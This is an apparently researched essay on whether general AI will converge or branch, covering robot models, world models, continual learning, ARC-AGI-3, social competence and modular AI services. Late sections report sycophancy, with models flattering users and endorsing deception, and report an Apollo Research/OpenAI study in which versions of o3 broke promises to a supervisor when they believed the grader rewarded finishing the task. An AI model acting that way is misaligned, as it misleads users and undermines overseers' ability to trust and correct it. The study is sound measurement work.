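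Robots also transfer skills between bodies. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company's π0.7 model folded clothes with two industrial arms, although all its folding demonstrations came from much smaller, hobby-grade arms. Google DeepMind's on-device model needs some practice with a new body. With a few hours of data per task, it reached success rates of 53.3% on one unfamiliar robot and 75.6% on another, compared with 6.7% and 33.3% for the previous version. Some of these percentages could come from as few as 15 trials. If 53.3% represents eight successes in 15, the true success rate could be between about 30% and 75%, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

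Building a robot's control model from a language model does not guarantee that the robot will use the language model's knowledge. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a small experiment in which a robot always faced the same four objects, so which one to pick up or stack depended only on the instruction. An existing vision-language-action (VLA) model made the same movement whatever the instruction was, and never succeeded. A modified version succeeded half the time with the original wording and 40% of the time with a paraphrase. High scores on familiar tasks can hide such problems. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) cites experiments in which a model handled several changes, such as new lighting or a different tabletop, one at a time but failed when they were combined.

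Other failures have little to do with understanding. Labellerr's *Gemini Robotics 2* reports that when an earlier Gemini Robotics model controlled a humanoid, it picked up 68.4% of objects from a table but only 45.7% from the floor. "Pick up the cup" means the same in both places, so the difference must come mainly from bending, reaching and keeping balance. Hands are another difficulty. According to eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*, the model succeeded at 89.6% of precise insertions with a two-fingered gripper but at only 40% of attempts to seal a plastic bag with a five-fingered hand. The tasks differ, so these figures don't fairly compare the gripper with the hand, but Google DeepMind also describes multi-fingered manipulation as a challenge.

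### Predicting what an action will do

A basic VLA copies the movements a person would probably make in the same situation, without having to predict their results. Several rival designs first learn a world model and then use it to choose actions, which should help where there is nobody to copy.

Yann LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a summary of the missing part of a scene instead of every pixel. In a video of a car driving past a tree, for example, the exact movement of each leaf is unpredictable and doesn't matter, so a model that has to predict pixels wastes computation on it. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (June 2025) learned from over a million hours of internet video. During training, one network, the encoder, turns the visible parts of a video into lists of numbers, and a second network predicts the numbers for the hidden parts. If the encoder gave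 every video the same numbers, they would be perfectly predictable but useless. To prevent this, V-JEPA 2 takes its target numbers from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which training cannot adjust directly to make the prediction easier.

This stage involves no actions. Meta then trained another predictor on less than 62 hours of video from robot arms, along with the arms' movements. To carry out a task, the robot receives a picture of the goal and looks for the action a that minimises

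|P(z, a) − g|

where z is the encoder's summary of the current camera image, g is its summary of the goal picture, and P(z, a) is the predicted summary after the action. The program tries hundreds of random actions, keeps the best, tries variations on those, and carries out the winner. Then it takes a new picture and starts again.

Meta tested V-JEPA 2 on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data, making ten attempts at each task in each laboratory. The robot moved a cup to a target in 80% of attempts and a box in 65%. Octo, a VLA trained on far more robot data, managed 15% and 10%, but it was a small model from 2024 and much weaker than π0.5. V-JEPA 2 also needed pictures of the intermediate steps, took about 16 seconds to compute each action, and was sensitive to the camera's position. A model that predicted whole video frames took four minutes per action and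 never succeeded in moving either object. In 2026 Meta reported that a successor, V-JEPA 2.1, had raised the success rate for grasping by 20 percentage points.

Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in September 2025, does its planning in advance. It learned to predict the next frames of the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded play, including the players' mouse and keyboard actions. The resulting simulator runs in real time on a single chip. The agent then practised inside this simulator by reinforcement learning, without playing the real game. This practice lets the trained agent choose each action immediately.

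In the real game, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long attempts and found a diamond in 0.7%. A diamond can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and no earlier agent had found one after learning only from recordings. Dreamer 4 made iron pickaxes nearly three times as often as an agent that the team built by fine-tuning Gemma 3, a vision-language model from Google, on the same recordings. Dreamer 4 did not start from a language model, so this is direct evidence against the idea that adaptable agents have to be built from general models. However, Gemma 3 was fairly small, and its agent only imitated the players, so Dreamer 4's advantage may have come from its practice and not from the lack of language.

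AXIOM, a system built on active inference, is the furthest from a language model. VERSES, a company whose chief scientist is Karl Friston, presented it in May 2025. AXIOM divides each frame of a simple video game into objects, then predicts how each object will move and what will happen when two meet. It describes movement with a small set of patterns, such as falling or bouncing, adds a pattern when none fits, and merges similar ones. It chooses actions by expected free energy, so it weighs the points it expects to score against what it would learn.

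VERSES gave AXIOM 10,000 moves to learn each of ten games. In every game, it matched or beat two strong reinforcement learning programs, one of which was DreamerV3, the predecessor of Dreamer 4. AXIOM had at most 1.6 million adjustable numbers, compared with DreamerV3's 420 million. But VERSES also designed the games, and their simple coloured shapes suit a program built on the assumption that the world is made of separate objects. The bitter lesson is a reason for some caution, since built-in assumptions often help most in small tests. AXIOM's results are little evidence of how it would perform in kitchens, where objects bend, spill and block one another from view.

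Mainstream robotics is already absorbing these designs. In *Flex-π*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) present a model that predicts future images, the three-dimensional layout of the scene and the robot's actions together. They report that it succeeded up to two to six times as often as the best alternatives on delicate two-handed tasks, and that it can run faster than π0.5. Google DeepMind used Argon to build simulations of real scenes in which Gemini Robotics 2.5 could practise thousands of variations of a task. Dreamer's central idea, practice in a learned or generated world, is therefore no longer an alternative to general models, because a general model can supply that world.

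### Learning something new without losing the old

Catastrophic forgetting is a serious problem for adaptable agents because they have to keep learning after they leave the laboratory. For example, a robot might set its grip with two weights, *a* and *b*, using a force of *a* newtons for any glass and *b* newtons more if the glass is full. An empty glass needs 1 newton and a full one needs 4, so the correct weights are *a* = 1 and *b* = 3.

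The robot practises with full glasses first. Both weights start at zero and rise equally until they add up to 4, so each is 2. It then practises with empty glasses. Its grip of 2 newtons is too strong, so training lowers a to 1. The weight b doesn't affect the grip on empty glasses, so it stays at 2. The robot now holds an empty glass correctly, but grips a full one with only 3 newtons and drops it. It has forgotten its first task, even though a different pair of weights would have worked for both.

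| Training | a | b | Grip on full glass (needs 4) | Grip on empty glass (needs 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full glasses only | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Then empty glasses | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Then empty glasses, with a penalty for changing the weights | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Then empty glasses, with some full ones mixed in | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The penalty in the third row is a simple form of elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017. It discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. In this example it produces a compromise that is wrong for both glasses, because it protects each weight separately when only their sum matters. Mixing in old examples, known as replay, finds the right answer. A third remedy allows only changes that keep the old outputs the same, here lowering a and raising b by the same amount, which also leads to 1 and 3.

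Replay works well for large language models. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) trained existing models with up to 10 billion weights further on new text. When they mixed in a small share of old text and used a suitable learning-rate schedule, the models did about as well as ones retrained from scratch on all the old and new text, using a fraction of the compute. But replay requires storing old data, and a household robot may not be allowed to keep recordings of its owners.

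Another approach is to change as little of the model as possible. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin and colleagues (2025) used a language model with a large table of memory slots, only a few of which are used for each input. They taught it new facts, then tested it on general knowledge questions it could previously answer. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced its score by 89%, and a common method that trains a small add-on reduced it by 71%. When they updated only the slots that were used unusually often for the new facts, the score fell by 11% and the model learned the facts just as well. However, an agent that lost 11% of its general knowledge with each lesson would still forget most of it after repeated lessons.

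Some evidence suggests that robots built on general models forget less. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models Are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) found that these models lost far less of their old skills than smaller models trained from scratch, and that replaying a small amount of old data could eliminate the forgetting. If this holds outside the laboratory, it weakens one of the main reasons for expecting a separate branch of adaptable agents.

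Even so, current robots improve in rounds that engineers control. Physical Intelligence collected its π*0.6 model's own attempts and people's corrections, retrained the model on them and then redeployed it (November 2025). This more than doubled the model's speed on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved its failures. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a similar process for customers, who upload data from their own robots and fine-tune a model for each application.

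Kuehn, La Delfa and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Co-exist, So Must Embodied Artificial Agents*, consider this inadequate for robots that live with people. They call such robots "stagnant" because their abilities stay fixed while the people around them keep changing. In one hospital, physicians considered the handwriting and wear on patients' record cards as well as the words, a habit that no general data set would contain. If robots can't adapt to such habits, people will adapt to the robots, and homes and workplaces may become more alike. Retraining every night might solve much of this problem, so it is unclear how much of their argument depends on learning from moment to moment.

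### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which François Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests learning in unfamiliar settings without requiring a physical body. It is a set of small turn-based games on a grid of coloured squares. Players get no rules or stated goal, so they have to explore, work out what each action does, guess the goal and plan how to reach it.

The scoring rewards efficiency, so programs that win by trying everything score poorly. As the foundation introduced it, the score for a level is the number of actions a person needed divided by the number the AI needed, with the result squared and capped at 1. An AI that takes 20 actions where a person took 10 therefore gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. People can solve all the games, but the leading AI models scored below 1% at the launch.

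Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had nearly solved the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores, each with a different "harness", the software that connects the model to the game. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which passes on only the notes that the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a second harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and compresses long histories. With that harness, it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with the second kind of harness by December.

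*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) argues that the higher score belongs to the harness, the software around the model. The harness clearly matters. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a game in which the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol could not get past the first level with the standard harness but solved all six levels with OpenAI's. But OpenAI's harness adds no knowledge of the games. It mostly stops the model from losing its earlier thoughts, which human players keep without help, so it seems fairer to count memory as part of the system.

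Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and created a shorthand to track the state of the game and plan its moves. A general model therefore built a world model while it was playing, in something close to language, without changing its weights. This is a strong point in favour of convergence, because exploration, goal-finding and planning were supposed to be what passive training leaves out.

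Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with a specialised program that runs offline and scored 72.56%. This is higher than GPT-6 Astra's score with the standard harness, though the two were tested under different conditions. A small system designed for this kind of learning may therefore be the better choice where a large model is unavailable or too expensive.

The games also leave out much of what makes a kitchen difficult. The games pause while the model computes its next move, their squares have no weight or friction, and a wrong move breaks nothing. Astra stores what it learns in a game only in its notes and saved reasoning. A household robot that learned this way would have to keep an ever longer record of the household, or move what it had learned into its weights and risk forgetting something else.

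### An extension of general models or a separate branch

Nearly all leading robot models are built on vision-language models, which is good but not conclusive evidence for convergence. Engineers may start with vision-language models because equally large models of physical interaction don't exist. Pezzulo and colleagues similarly explain that no other kind of data is available on the scale of text. Language may turn out to be useful for getting started but unnecessary later.

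The evidence usually given for a split between robot systems and general models is inconclusive. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Intelligence*, identify data collection as a critical bottleneck for robots in which a single network turns camera images into motor commands. But a developer who has collected physical data can add it to a general model's training, just as developers added images to text. The need for quick reactions does favour a small model on the robot, such as Google DeepMind's on-device vision-language-action model. Yet that model comes from the same family as Google's general models, so it is a specialised product of a shared line of research. The need for physical data and speed would produce a lasting split only if general models stopped being a useful starting point for robots.

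An experiment could test this. Researchers would build two robot models with the same number of weights, the same reaction time and the same robot data. One would start from a general vision-language model, and the other from video and recorded actions with no text beyond the instructions. The researchers would compare the models' success rates in homes new to both, and repeat the comparison with 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 hours of robot data. If the first model stays ahead even with the most data, general knowledge contributes something that physical experience doesn't replace, and the two lines belong together. If the second catches up, language helped only while robot data was limited. If the second overtakes the first, there is a positive reason for the lines to separate.

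None of the existing comparisons does this. RT-2 was much larger than RT-1, and Figure varied the physical data but not the starting point. Dreamer 4 beat the Gemma agent in a video game, but the two were trained by different methods and compared at only one amount of data. The experiment would also need many more trials than robotics companies usually run, because reliably distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 50% one takes about 400 trials of each model.

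## What socially competent systems require and how they perform

A robot that can clean any kitchen may still be hard to live with if it throws away a child's drawing or repeats a private conversation to a guest. Avoiding such mistakes takes social competence, which requires at least four abilities. A system needs to infer what other people believe and want, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. It needs to cooperate, working for a shared benefit even when it could gain by leaving the work to others. It needs to follow norms, the rules a group expects its members to keep even when nobody is watching. And it needs to sustain relationships, adjusting to particular people over months or years while remaining good for them.

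A system can have some of these abilities without the others. A con artist is very good at working out what people believe but uses this to exploit them. A machine can also promote cooperation without understanding anyone. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a few bots that behaved randomly helped networks of people to coordinate. In another, players who always cooperated kept more selfish people cooperating too.

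Relationships are probably the hardest of the four to define. Kuehn and colleagues propose that a robot "co-exists" with a person if each influences the other and, after enough time, both judge the situation to be at least as good as it would have been without the interaction. This definition allows for a difficult first month, and it excludes a robot that does its chores well but disrupts the household. It is less helpful when the machine changes the person's judgement, because somebody who has come to depend on a flattering chatbot may sincerely prefer life with it.

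### Predicting what people do and answering for what one should do

In *AGI imagined*, Zilberman (2026) argues that a purely computational AGI would probably struggle to understand social life, and proposes a "Social AGI" that would internalise norms and hold recognised roles in institutions. Zilberman distinguishes predicting social conduct from participating in it. When people regularly break a norm, a predictor expects them to break it again, but a participant is still accountable for following it, explains its own conduct by it, and accepts correction when it falls short.

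Suppose a hospital requires staff to check a patient's wristband before every dose of medicine, but on busy nights they skip the check four times out of five. A robot that copied what staff usually do would skip it too, whereas a participant would check the wristband. If a participant missed a check, it would not excuse this by saying that the nurses rarely check either.

A good predictor could learn the norm too, because people write rules down and complain when others break them. A language model would very likely give the right answer if asked what a nurse should do. So the two robots might have the same knowledge and differ only in whether the norm governs their actions when habit or reward favours breaking it. Zilberman's own criterion, "functional social understanding", is similar. It requires a structured representation of norms and roles that regulates the system's actions, but not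 consciousness or feelings, so researchers can look for it in behaviour.

They also have to decide whose norms to look for. Zilberman's participant has a role in one society, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want decisions about future AI to include people who have so far been left out. If norms vary a lot between communities, social systems may need many local versions, though a developer could make these by adapting copies of one general model.

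### The argument that social life produces general intelligence

Zilberman, following the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, thinks social life has to form an agent from the start, whereas most engineers would add social skill to a finished agent. Vygotsky held that every higher mental function appears first between people and only later within the child, a process he called internalisation. For example, when an infant reaches for a toy and cannot grasp it, a parent takes the movement as a request and hands over the toy. After enough of these exchanges, the infant understands what the movement means to other people and starts to point on purpose.

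The psychologist Michael Tomasello gives a similar role to shared intentionality, the capacity to share attention and intentions with others, as two people do when they carry a table together. In *Social Neuro AI*, Bolotta and Dumas (2021) draw on this work to argue that social interaction is the neglected "dark matter" of AI. In one experiment they cite, most chimpanzees learned a new way to get food when their group included a trained expert, and none did in a group without one. They also cite research in which shared attention and imitation were the best predictors of language development in autistic children. This finding is a correlation, so some other ability could explain both the social skills and the language development.

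Learning from others also lets knowledge accumulate. Each generation starts with what the last one knew, so a student can use calculus without inventing it.

In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) turn these ideas into a proposal for building AI. They argue that a model trained on a fixed collection of data can learn only the relationships in that data. A program that knew everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which helped start quantum physics, could not have predicted the result. An agent can collect new data by acting, but in a small, unchanging world it soon finds a good routine and stops encountering anything new. Other learners prevent this, because every improvement by one of them changes the world for the rest. When cheetahs become faster, gazelles come under pressure to become faster too, which puts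 new pressure on the cheetahs. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues hope that machines in such a society would keep building on one another's discoveries, which they call compounding innovation.

They concede that no existing algorithm achieves this. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, play eventually stops producing anything new. Imitation can also replace innovation if new ideas are hard to find. And learners who talk to one another may just settle into like-minded groups, as 50 simulated active inference agents did in Kastel, Hesp and colleagues' *Small steps for mankind* (2023).

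Even if human intelligence depends on social life, a machine might not need to take part in it, because language models learn from centuries of teaching, argument and gossip that people have already written down. The double-slit example is also less persuasive than it was in 2024, since general models have now proved theorems that nobody had written down. But those proofs follow from axioms that people already accept, while the result of a new physical experiment may not follow from anything people have written. The social path is therefore more plausible as a way to go beyond human knowledge than as a requirement for matching it.

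Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, also start from the fact that these models inherit human culture, but conclude that the models are not agents. They compare them to libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know, although none understands the whole economy. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants. An intelligent agent, by contrast, acts on a changing world, revises its beliefs and sets itself new goals. Farrell and Shalizi repeated in *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that treating large models as agents in the making is a category error.

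On one view, a chatbot's social competence belongs to the people who wrote its training data. This describes a model that has only learned to predict text well. It is less convincing for a model that has since learned by reinforcement to carry out tasks that take a person a day or more, even though people still choose the tasks. A chatbot may also draw its competence from other people and still be an agent itself. A company, for example, processes information from many people, as a market does, but it also signs and breaks contracts, and others hold it responsible.

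### How developers train social behaviour

Text teaches a model how people behave, including how they lie and bully, so developers train it further to behave well. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score, r, that fits their choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

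The language model then practises writing replies that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. If β is the weight of that penalty, ideal training would end with

new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

A smaller β lets the scores change the model more. In either case, the model learns to produce what raters prefer, which is only a stand-in for what is good for them.

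Other methods reduce the need for raters. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own replies according to written principles. Anthropic's later "character training" works similarly, but with traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. The model writes several replies to a message, ranks them by how well they fit the traits, and learns from the rankings.

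Zilberman thinks training on written principles still teaches models to comply with rules more than to internalise them, and prefers the approach in an experiment by Rong and Kleiman-Weiner. A teacher rewarded their agent for good behaviour, such as helping another agent, and the agent learned to predict those rewards. After the teacher left, it kept rewarding itself and continued to help, even in new surroundings, while an ordinary agent soon lost the behaviour. Zilberman admits that the agent has no representation of itself and no way to settle a conflict between two values. It is unclear how much this approach would improve a chatbot, because an ordinary model loses a behaviour in this way only if it keeps learning after the rewards stop.

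Developers can also train agents by having them play with one another. Bolotta and Dumas describe agents that coordinated better when they received a reward for influencing what others did. However, the number of situations grows very fast. Seven players with ten options each can combine them in ten million ways every turn.

An agent that practises only with copies of itself may also learn habits that people don't share. This matters little in chess, where an unfamiliar style can still win, but it is a serious problem in Diplomacy, where a player needs allies. Meta researchers found in 2021 that a Diplomacy program trained purely by self-play did badly when the other six players behaved more like people.

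Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy program, therefore began with records of human games, more than 40,000 of which included the players' messages. Its planner used the same form of rule as the one for human feedback, but the old odds came from a model of how people play, and the expected result of the game replaced r. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people choose an attack nine times as often as a retreat, that the retreat has an expected result 0.1 higher, and that β is 0.05. The odds of retreating rise from 1/9 to 1/9 × e², or about 0.82, which is a probability of 45%. This rule let the planner improve on human play while still predicting human-like moves from people. Filters then removed Cicero's messages that made no sense or revealed too much.

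In its online games, Cicero's average score was more than twice that of its human opponents, but this may be weaker evidence of social skill than it appears. Wongkamjan and colleagues, in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), studied over 200 hours of further play and found that Cicero usually beat people through better strategy but was worse than they were at deception and persuasion. Duffy, Paech and colleagues showed in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) that general language models can play the full game without special training. Negotiation therefore no longer requires a purpose-built system, though general models may not play the game as well as Cicero.

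### Tests of understanding other people

The standard test of theory of mind is the false-belief task. In one version, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and Sam, who can't see inside, reads the label. To predict that Sam expects chocolate, a child has to set aside their own knowledge that the bag contains popcorn. Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford University, reported in early 2023 that GPT-3.5 could solve such tasks about as well as nine-year-olds.

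In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made small changes to the stories. When the bag was transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that Sam believed it held chocolate. It gave 98% when Sam could not read, and 87% when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself. Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a high average score. If a machine answers a hundred small multiplications correctly but cannot do 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers without learning to multiply. GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and beat them on irony, but *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same worry about it because its training data probably included the tests.

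de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, avoided the problem by writing new stories that used Ullman's alterations. All five systems did fairly well except where somebody had moved an object but it remained in plain view, either in a transparent container or on top of something.

| System | Ten questions with other alterations | Four questions with a moved object in plain view |
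|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90% | 0% |
| Grok 3 mini | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 25% |
| Claude, without reasoning | 70% | 0% |

In one of the failed stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves the flower onto a suitcase. Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would come back and look on the chest. But anyone who pictures the room knows that Adu will see the flower on the suitcase. De Haan and colleagues think the models have trouble picturing the scene. Similarly, *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) had found that models often failed because they missed common-sense inferences, such as that a person who sees a transparent container also sees what is in it. If this explanation is right, the models are weaker at understanding the physical world than at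 understanding minds. The test is small, though, and stronger models have since replaced the ones in it.

Language models have also passed a version of Turing's conversational test. In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), 284 people played 1,023 games. In each game, an interrogator spent up to five minutes exchanging typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the person. Some models had instructions to act like an introverted young person who uses slang.

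| System | How often interrogators took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with the persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, with the persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, without it | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without it | 36% |
| ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without it | 21% |

GPT-4.5 seemed more human than the people it competed with, but only when it played a character. The conversations were also short, with a median of eight messages. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) reports that GPT-4-Turbo failed a version of the test with no fixed time limit. GPT-4-Turbo is an older model, though, so the extra time may not be why it failed.

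Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, point out that a machine can pass as human either because its replies are just like a person's or because the judge misses the differences. They showed more than 3,800 people pairs of short answers, one by a person and one by a GPT model, about stories involving lies, irony and misunderstandings. On a scale where 0 means guessing, people scored 1.36 at picking out GPT-4's answers but only 0.77 for GPT-5's. GPT-5, acting as the judge, scored 2.09. Even a simple statistical program could tell GPT-5's answers from human ones 92.5% of the time, using features such as punctuation and typing errors, so people were mostly missing differences that were there. Typing errors aren't a measure of how well a writer understands irony, so fooling a judge and understanding people seem to be largely separate skills.

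Tests of emotional intelligence are more direct. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025), six language models averaged 81% on five standard tests, compared with 56% for people in the original studies. *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) reports similar results on tests of choosing the best response to a social situation. These results are good evidence against Zilberman's expectation that a computational system would struggle to understand social life. But the tests measure only knowledge of the best response, and a person who knows the best way to calm an angry colleague can still lose their temper.

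### Cooperation, persuasion and companionship

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use what they know about others. In one game, two players prefer different options but both do better if they choose the same one, so people often take turns. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, even though it could predict that the other player would alternate. It began to take turns when the researchers told it to predict the other player's move before choosing. In a game where each player is tempted to betray the other, GPT-4 never cooperated again after a single betrayal. GPT-4 is an old model, but the results show that a system can predict what others will do and still cooperate badly.

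Persuasion seems to depend even less on understanding a particular person. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference. The most persuasive models packed their replies with factual claims, and a larger share of those claims were false than in less persuasive models' replies. This might work in a single conversation, but people who dealt with such a system regularly would probably stop trusting it.

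Companionship involves longer interactions, but the evidence about it is weaker. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review from July 2026, describes the benefits as best established for chatbots that deliver structured therapy, and only over short periods. It describes the evidence that companion chatbots relieve loneliness as preliminary or emerging. According to the review, researchers have documented dependence in some groups but have not measured how often chatbots cause it.

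In the largest early trial, Fang and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. By the end, the heaviest users were lonelier, depended more on the chatbot and socialised less with people. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether it used voice or text, but people chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the reverse. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* (2026) cites a large Japanese study in which companion users reported greater well-being, especially if they were very lonely. It also cites studies that link heavy use to worse outcomes.

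A survey of older adults in Guangzhou, *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (2026), may help explain the conflict. People who used AI for company were less lonely than those who did not, particularly if they had few human contacts. Among users, however, those who depended on AI more were lonelier. The survey was conducted only once, so it can't show cause and effect, but it suggests that researchers should measure dependence separately from use.

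### Pleasing people instead of helping them

The main failure of socially trained models is sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear. Training on human preferences can produce it even if raters like flattery only slightly more than honesty. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a flattering reply to a weak business plan over an honest one. The reward model then scores the flattering reply 0.41 higher. If the model starts out equally likely to give either reply and β is 0.1, ideal training raises the odds of flattery to e^(0.41/0.1), or about 58 to 1. The model then gives the flattering reply 98% of the time, even though 40% of raters preferred the honest one.

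In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the updated model was so sycophantic that it praised obviously bad ideas. The company concluded that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the training that limited flattery.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models for *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel from their own lives, those who talked to a sycophantic model became more certain that they were right and less willing to reconcile. They also trusted that model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains on user ratings,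 or judges its product by how often people return, will therefore tend to make sycophancy worse.

A model can also learn to aim for whatever its grader rewards in training, and that grader is often another program. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task.

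| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two copies grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Comparing two copies matters because the documents might change the model's behaviour just by mentioning honesty a lot. To check the method, the researchers also trained three models, one to flatter the user, one the grader and one the company's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trying to please. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* describes the method more briefly.

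These were unfinished versions of o3, and the trend appeared on only some tasks, but the result is still a clear case of prediction without participation. The later version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader wanted honesty. Anyone who saw only that copy would think it behaved excellently, but its honesty depended on what it believed the grader wanted. Psychologists would call this compliance, because someone who has internalised a norm follows it without outside rewards.

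It also shows that social competence doesn't automatically improve as models become more capable. A model that gets better at working out what its judges want can use that skill to serve or manipulate them, and ordinary training may not distinguish the two.

### A separate branch or a different kind of training

The case for a separate branch differs across the four abilities. General models already infer beliefs and emotions well, and they learned to do so mostly from text, so this ability adds little to the case. They cooperate less reliably, but GPT-4 improved after a single extra instruction, which suggests that it had the knowledge but wasn't using it.

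Norms and relationships are harder because the usual training rewards immediate approval rather than long-term benefit. Someone can rate a reply in a few seconds, but it may take a year to find out whether a chatbot has been good for them. AlphaZero could learn from millions of quick games, but friendships take too long to repeat at that scale. A lasting relationship also requires a system to remember a person and keep adjusting to them, so it depends on the same continual learning that household robots need.

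None of this clearly requires a different kind of model. A developer could take a general model, give it a lasting memory, and reward it for what people think of its advice after six months rather than immediately. That would be slow and expensive, and some users might prefer a model that flatters them, so companies may well sell separate products for companionship and for work. Both products could still be copies of one model with different training.

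The case for a separate branch would be much stronger if an agent that learned among people from the start kept promises or adapted to a household more reliably than a general model with this later training. Vygotsky's account of childhood gives some reason to expect this result, but Zilberman describes only what such an agent would need, and Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's helpful agent is far too simple to settle the question.

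## Systems assembled from specialised parts

An AI companion, a protein designer and a household robot could be separate systems but be offered to people as one product. A user would type a request, and software would send each part to the system that handled it best. The user could not tell from using the product whether AI research had followed one path or several.

### Comprehensive AI services

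*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes the fullest early case for such an arrangement, which it calls "comprehensive AI services". Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document, and then stops. The collection as a whole has general ability because it includes services that develop new ones. Many writers at the time instead pictured superintelligence as a single agent that pursues its own goals and rewrites itself.

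Suppose somebody asks for something that no existing service can do. One service interprets the request and asks about anything unclear. Others suggest designs, train and test a new system, monitor it in use and upgrade it. The finished system doesn't contain the services that built it, so a translation system, for example, cannot redesign itself. Drexler expects this automation to extend to more and more of AI research because the research consists of human tasks, which AI will gradually automate. AI could therefore speed up its own development without any single program improving itself.

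A bounded task can still require broad knowledge. A translator benefits from knowing chemistry, history and psychology, but uses them only to translate. Services that work separately can also learn together. A maker of self-driving cars, for example, can pool the cars' experience, train one improved program and send it to all of them.

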